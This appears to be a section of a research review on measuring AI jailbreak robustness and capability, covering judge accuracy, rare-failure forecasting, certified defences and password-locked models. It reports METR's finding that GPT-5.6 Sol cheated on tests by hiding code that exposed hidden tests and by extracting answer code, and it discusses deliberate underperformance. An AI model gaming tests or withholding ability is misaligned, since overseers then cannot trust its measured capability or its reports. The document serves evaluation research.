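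*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) gives a more favourable picture of automated judges. Mu compared six of them on two sets of human-labelled answers, using the same 27-billion-parameter model wherever a method needed a general model. The most accurate was JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions, scores the answer on each and combines the scores by importance. Its verdicts matched the human labels for 92.3 percent of one set and 95.2 percent of the other. StrongREJECT came second on both, and judges that relied on a single overall verdict did worse.

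Accuracy can still be misleading. JailbreakBench's judge was 85.5 percent accurate on the second set, but more than a third of the answers it counted as successes were failures. Only 73 of the 330 answers in that set were real successes, so a judge that rejected every answer would have been 78 percent accurate. Even JADES counted 3.9 percent of the failures in that set as successes, which is too many for a test with 50 attempts per request. Its error rate would probably be lower on a set that included refusals, which are easier to judge.

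### When a model cheats on a task

Capability tests often use a program to judge success, for example by checking whether software passes a set of hidden tests. A model can sometimes pass without doing the task. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness.

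METR normally counts a cheating run as a failure. For Sol, it also calculated the 50% time horizon in two other ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview under the usual rule, which doesn't count cheating as success. If cheating does count, Sol is far ahead of both.

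The treatments give such different results because they measure different things. Suppose a model makes six attempts at a long task, solves it honestly once, fails honestly once and cheats four times. Its success rate is 17 percent if cheating counts as failure, 50 percent if the tester discards those runs and 83 percent if cheating counts as success. Counting cheating as failure is right for a client who needs the work done, but it understates the model's ability if the model could have solved the task honestly and took a shortcut. Counting it as success credits the model with programming skill when it may only have been good at finding holes in the test. Discarding the runs overstates ability if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck.

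METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. All of them depend on how it detects or treats cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and people to flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers then decide how to score them. Any cheating run they miss counts as a success even under the strict rule. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why its upper limit is so high, at 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR also considers its tasks unreliable above 16 hours. The estimates of 71 and 270 hours are far beyond that limit, and the interval for the 11.3-hour estimate extends past it.

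METR also thinks that the harness prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. A tester could fix the known loopholes, state the rules more clearly and run the same tasks again. That would give better evidence of what Sol can do without cheating than any rescoring of the existing runs.

METR instead relied on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

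## What a search that finds nothing shows

One working jailbreak proves that a model has a weakness, and one solved task proves that it has an ability, as long as the judge is right and the model didn't cheat or guess. A failed search proves much less, because showing that no weakness exists would mean ruling out every admissible attack, and nobody can try them all.

A search therefore gives only a lower limit. If the best attack a tester has found succeeds on 30 percent of requests, the best possible attack succeeds on at least 30 percent and may succeed on all of them. If the best prompt so far gets a model to solve 40 percent of a set of tasks, a better prompt may get it to solve more. To call a model safe, a tester needs an upper limit on how much the best possible attack could achieve or how much the model could do.

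### The rule of three

Random sampling can provide such a limit for attacks drawn in the same way. If n random attacks from a pool all fail, the share p that works is limited by the formula behind FAR.AI's minimum cost for a jailbreak:

upper limit on p, with 95 percent confidence ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

All 1,000 of FAR.AI's random draws failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the share of universal jailbreaks in the pool below about 0.3 percent in each domain. If every combination was equally likely to be drawn, that still allows 300,000 working attacks or more. The limit is looser for any single strategy. FAR.AI spread its draws over 23 core strategies, or about 43 draws each, so up to 7 percent of the attacks built on one strategy could work. If grading errors hid half of the working attacks, the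 overall limit would double to 0.6 percent.

The expert's 500 failed attacks can't be combined with the random draws to give a limit of 3/1,500, because the expert didn't choose them at random. On Grok 4.5, the expert's attacks worked about 12 times as often as random ones. Taken alone, the 500 failures suggest that attacks this expert assembled in the same way would work less than 0.6 percent of the time. If the twelvefold advantage also held on Fable 5, random attacks would work less than 0.05 percent of the time, a much tighter limit than the random draws give. But nobody can check that advantage on Fable 5, because neither kind of attack has broken it. All 500 attacks also came from one person, so they are weak evidence about what other experts could do.

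None of these limits applies to attacks drawn in another way, such as Franco's tree search, which did get harmful answers from Fable 5.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) make this dependence explicit in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They generate prompts by drawing random numbers and using a second model to help convert them into tokens. Changing the second model changed which prompts were likely, and their estimates of how often the tested model misbehaved changed substantially. They describe the estimates as reference measures for comparing models, not as forecasts of behaviour in use. Feng and colleagues similarly say that their predictions for repeated attempts hold only for the chosen requests and attack.

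### Rare answers to a single prompt

A model can also refuse a prompt hundreds of times and then comply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five open models without any jailbreak. They first took one answer per request, always using the most likely token, and then sampled 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1.0. The table shows the share of requests with at least one harmful answer:

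| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Judging errors probably don't explain the highest figures, even though they add up over so many answers. If all of Olmo's failures were judging errors, the error rate would still be only about one in 50,000. That rate could not explain Llama's 74 percent unless the judge makes more mistakes on Llama's answers.

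Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use a method called importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, and sample from that version instead. It gives harmful answers too often, so they correct for this by giving each harmful answer a weight:

weight = (probability of the answer from the original model) / (probability from the unsafe version)

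The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of answers. If 50 of 500 answers are harmful and the original model is a thousand times less likely to produce each one, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues used 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match the results of brute-force sampling.

The method requires access to the model's internals. It can also miss failures. If the original model can give some kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version rarely gives, the estimate will usually be too low. Harmless rewording changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one wording is weak evidence about another.

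### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A developer may test a thousand prompts before release and then receive billions from users. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how likely the riskiest of those later prompts is to produce the bad output. They measure this probability for each test prompt. The probabilities differ even when no test prompt has produced the bad output so far, and the highest ones show how quickly the risk grows as the number of prompts increases.

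They convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Let S be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a straight line for the upper end of many distributions:

ln S ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores. To forecast the riskiest of n prompts, they set S to 1/n and solve for the score:

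ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides the riskiest prompt's −ln p by the same factor. Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts the tenth-highest p is one in a million and the highest is one in 10,000. The values of −ln p are 13.8 and 9.2, so the factor is 1.5. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 prompts is two tenfold increases, so dividing 9.2 by 1.5 twice gives 4.1, and the riskiest prompt should succeed about 1.7 percent of the time.

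The main tests covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and four Anthropic models. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the results with those of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Their forecasts had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for the bell curve. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance, and theirs were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve.

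The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. If this figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. A developer can't tell in advance which group a forecast will fall into.

In most of these tests, p was the probability of one specific sentence, which a program can calculate directly. In a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method predicted whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time, and it was right in 75 percent of cases. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt, or users whose prompts differ in kind from the test prompts.

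In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 2,050 others. The forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, although the second set was only about eight times larger.

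The method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the test data and that the test set includes the kinds of prompts that turn out to be riskiest. Schwarzer and Niekum built an experiment in which the second assumption usually fails. Users try to extract a secret password from a model, and 0.32 percent of the prompts contain a GCG suffix. A set of 891 prompts has a 94 percent chance of including at least one of these, but a sample of 44 has an 87 percent chance of including none. In that case, the line describes only the ordinary prompts. A better statistical formula wouldn't help if the ordinary prompts carry little information about the rare ones.

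Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tune the model to make the forecast more accurate. This cut the squared error in the password experiment by a factor of about 60. Without safeguards, such training can make a model more predictable by making it worse. In one run, the forecast improved while the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore blocks the part of each update that would raise a prompt's risk. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, so the typical error fell by less than half. The training also needs examples of the rare prompts, so it helps little against an attack that nobody has thought of.

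Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of rare failures without extrapolating. They sample prompts, keep those with the most severe results, generate variations of them and repeat, raising the severity threshold each time. If each of two rounds keeps the top tenth and 30 percent of the final prompts reach the target severity, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3 percent. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers. They did not test for harmful answers. Because the search makes small changes to earlier prompts, it can miss a failure unlike anything in its first sample.

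### Proofs that cover small changes

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack in a stated set can change the result. The proof supports a stronger claim than a sample or a forecast can, but it covers only the attacks in that set.

Most certified defences for language models use smoothing, which combines the verdicts on many randomly altered copies of a prompt. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026), the certified radius is the largest number of token edits that provably can't change the combined verdict. Suppose each copy keeps k of a prompt's N tokens, and an attacker replaces r tokens. With C(N, k) as the number of ways to choose k tokens from N, a copy contains none of the replaced tokens with probability C(N − r, k)/C(N, k). Such a copy is the same as one made from the original prompt, so it gets the same verdict. The attacker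 can therefore affect only the other copies:

vote share after the attack ≥ vote share before − [1 − C(N − r, k)/C(N, k)]

The majority verdict can't change as long as the right-hand side is above one half. Suppose a harmful prompt has 40 tokens, each copy contains 10 of them, and 95 percent of copies get the verdict "harmful". After two tokens are replaced, that share is still at least 51 percent. After three, the guaranteed minimum is 36 percent, so the certified radius is 2.

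Keeping only 5 tokens per copy would raise the radius to 4 if the vote share stayed at 95 percent. But a classifier makes more mistakes when it is given only an eighth of a prompt. If the vote share fell to 80 percent, the radius would be 2 again. The defence also has to classify many copies of every prompt, harmless or not.

A proof that holds within a radius of a few tokens doesn't cover free rewording. An attacker who turns a request into a scene from a novel changes nearly every token, and PAIR does much the same automatically. Longer prompts don't solve this, because the attacker can rewrite those too. The proof also shows only that the classifier's verdict stays the same within the radius, not that it is correct. If the classifier wrongly accepts a newly written prompt, it will wrongly accept the small variations the proof covers as well.

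SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt, gets an answer to each and follows the majority. Its proof assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because the success rates of the attacks GCG and PAIR decline gradually as more characters change. It replaces the assumption with a probability ε that an attack still works on an altered copy. With ten independent copies, an attack succeeds on most of them about 0.6 percent of the time if ε is 0.2, and 38 percent of the time if ε is 0.5. Testers estimate ε from known attacks, so the result depends on those attacks, much as a score on a fixed set of attacks does.

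*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (May 2026) adds a step to smoothing that repairs the prompt after disrupting it. This addresses smoothing's main drawback, that random changes also damage ordinary requests. The paper claims a guarantee and a better balance between preventing harm and remaining helpful.

### Bounding capability from inside and outside

A tester can prove an upper limit on capability without any search when two equally common cases look identical to a model but require different answers. The model can't be right more than half the time on average across those cases, however long it reasons. For example, a model that sees only a patient's age can't distinguish two patients of the same age with different diseases. *LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026) proves the general result. Adding a blood test could remove the limit in this example, so any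 such limit applies only to a model with the specified information and tools.

For other cases, Liu proposes enclosing a model's capability between two shapes. The tester fixes a list of prompts, a list of possible answers and a budget. Each way of running the model gives a table of the probability of every answer to every prompt, and each table is a point in a space with many dimensions. Liu wants to locate the set of all tables the model can achieve within the budget, together with random mixtures of them.

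The inner hull consists of the tables the tester has obtained and all mixtures of them, so everything in it is achievable. To build the outer hull, the tester chooses many scoring rules, finds the best score the model can reach under each, and excludes every table that would score higher. The true set of achievable tables lies between the two hulls.

Suppose one way of prompting a model gets question 1 right 90 percent of the time and question 2 right 30 percent of the time, while another gets 40 and 80 percent. Each averages 60 percent, so the model can achieve at least that. If the tester also knows that no way of prompting can exceed 92 percent on question 1 or 85 percent on question 2, the average cannot exceed 88.5 percent. Liu's method would give a lower and upper limit like these for any weighting of the two questions, including ones the tester never tried.

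A tester can build the inner hull from successes alone, but the outer hull requires a limit that no prompt can exceed, and a failed search can't establish that limit. Liu's proof assumes that for every scoring rule the tester has come within a known distance, ε, of the best possible result. If an untried prompt could get question 1 right 99 percent of the time, the outer hull would exclude something the model can do, and the tester couldn't detect the mistake from the measurements. The method therefore gives an upper limit on capability only if the tester knows from another source how close elicitation came to the best possible result.

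Even with a known ε, the work grows exponentially with the number of prompts. For ten prompts with two possible answers each, Liu's formula gives more than 10²⁵ scoring rules as sufficient to bring the outer hull within 0.05 of the true set. That may be far more than necessary, but Liu also proves a minimum for a broad class of methods. In this example, halving the permitted error raises that minimum about 23-fold.

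Real users send more than ten different prompts. For tasks with two possible answers, Liu shows that a tester who measures the most common ones is left with a worst-case error of half the untested share of the workload. If the tested tasks make up 60 percent of the workload, the error can be as large as 0.2. If no task ever repeats, the worst-case error stays at 0.5 after any number of tests, which is no better than assuming even odds on every task.

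This theorem allows a model's success on one task to be unrelated to its success on every other task. In practice, models tend to do similarly well on similar tasks, and benchmarks depend on this. The theorem therefore limits what a tester can prove without assuming this pattern much more than it limits what a tester can predict.

### Recovering an ability that a model withholds

For an ordinary model, nobody knows how far the best elicitation so far is from the best possible. Researchers can measure the distance on a model they have prepared for the purpose. They take a model with a known ability and train it to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) call such models password-locked. A tester then tries to restore the ability without the password, for example by prompting or fine-tuning, and calculates

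share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If the model scores 80 percent with the password and 20 percent without it, and elicitation raises the lower score to 65 percent, the tester has recovered three quarters of the hidden ability.

A similar calculation is possible for the unlearning experiments by Che and colleagues, using the original model's score instead of the score with the password. The best tampering attack recovered all the accuracy in biology that the version trained with ELM had lost.

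With TAR, even tampering recovered only about 19 percent. Either the training had removed most of the knowledge or the attacks were too weak to restore it, and the score alone doesn't show which. A password-locked model avoids this ambiguity because researchers can enter the password and confirm that the ability is still there.

Improvement after fine-tuning is also ambiguous, because the training can teach a model a new ability as well as restore a hidden one. Researchers can check by giving the same training to a similar model that never had the ability. If the locked model gains 40 points and the comparison model gains 10, new learning probably accounts for about 10 of the 40.

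How far such results apply to other models depends on how similarly those models withhold the ability. Suppose a method restored the ability in all 30 locked models it was tried on. By the rule of three, it should fail on no more than about 10 percent of models locked in the same way. But a lock that researchers add with a short round of training may be much easier to undo than a tendency to underperform that developed during a model's main training. The 30 successes put no limit on how often the method would fail on models with that tendency.
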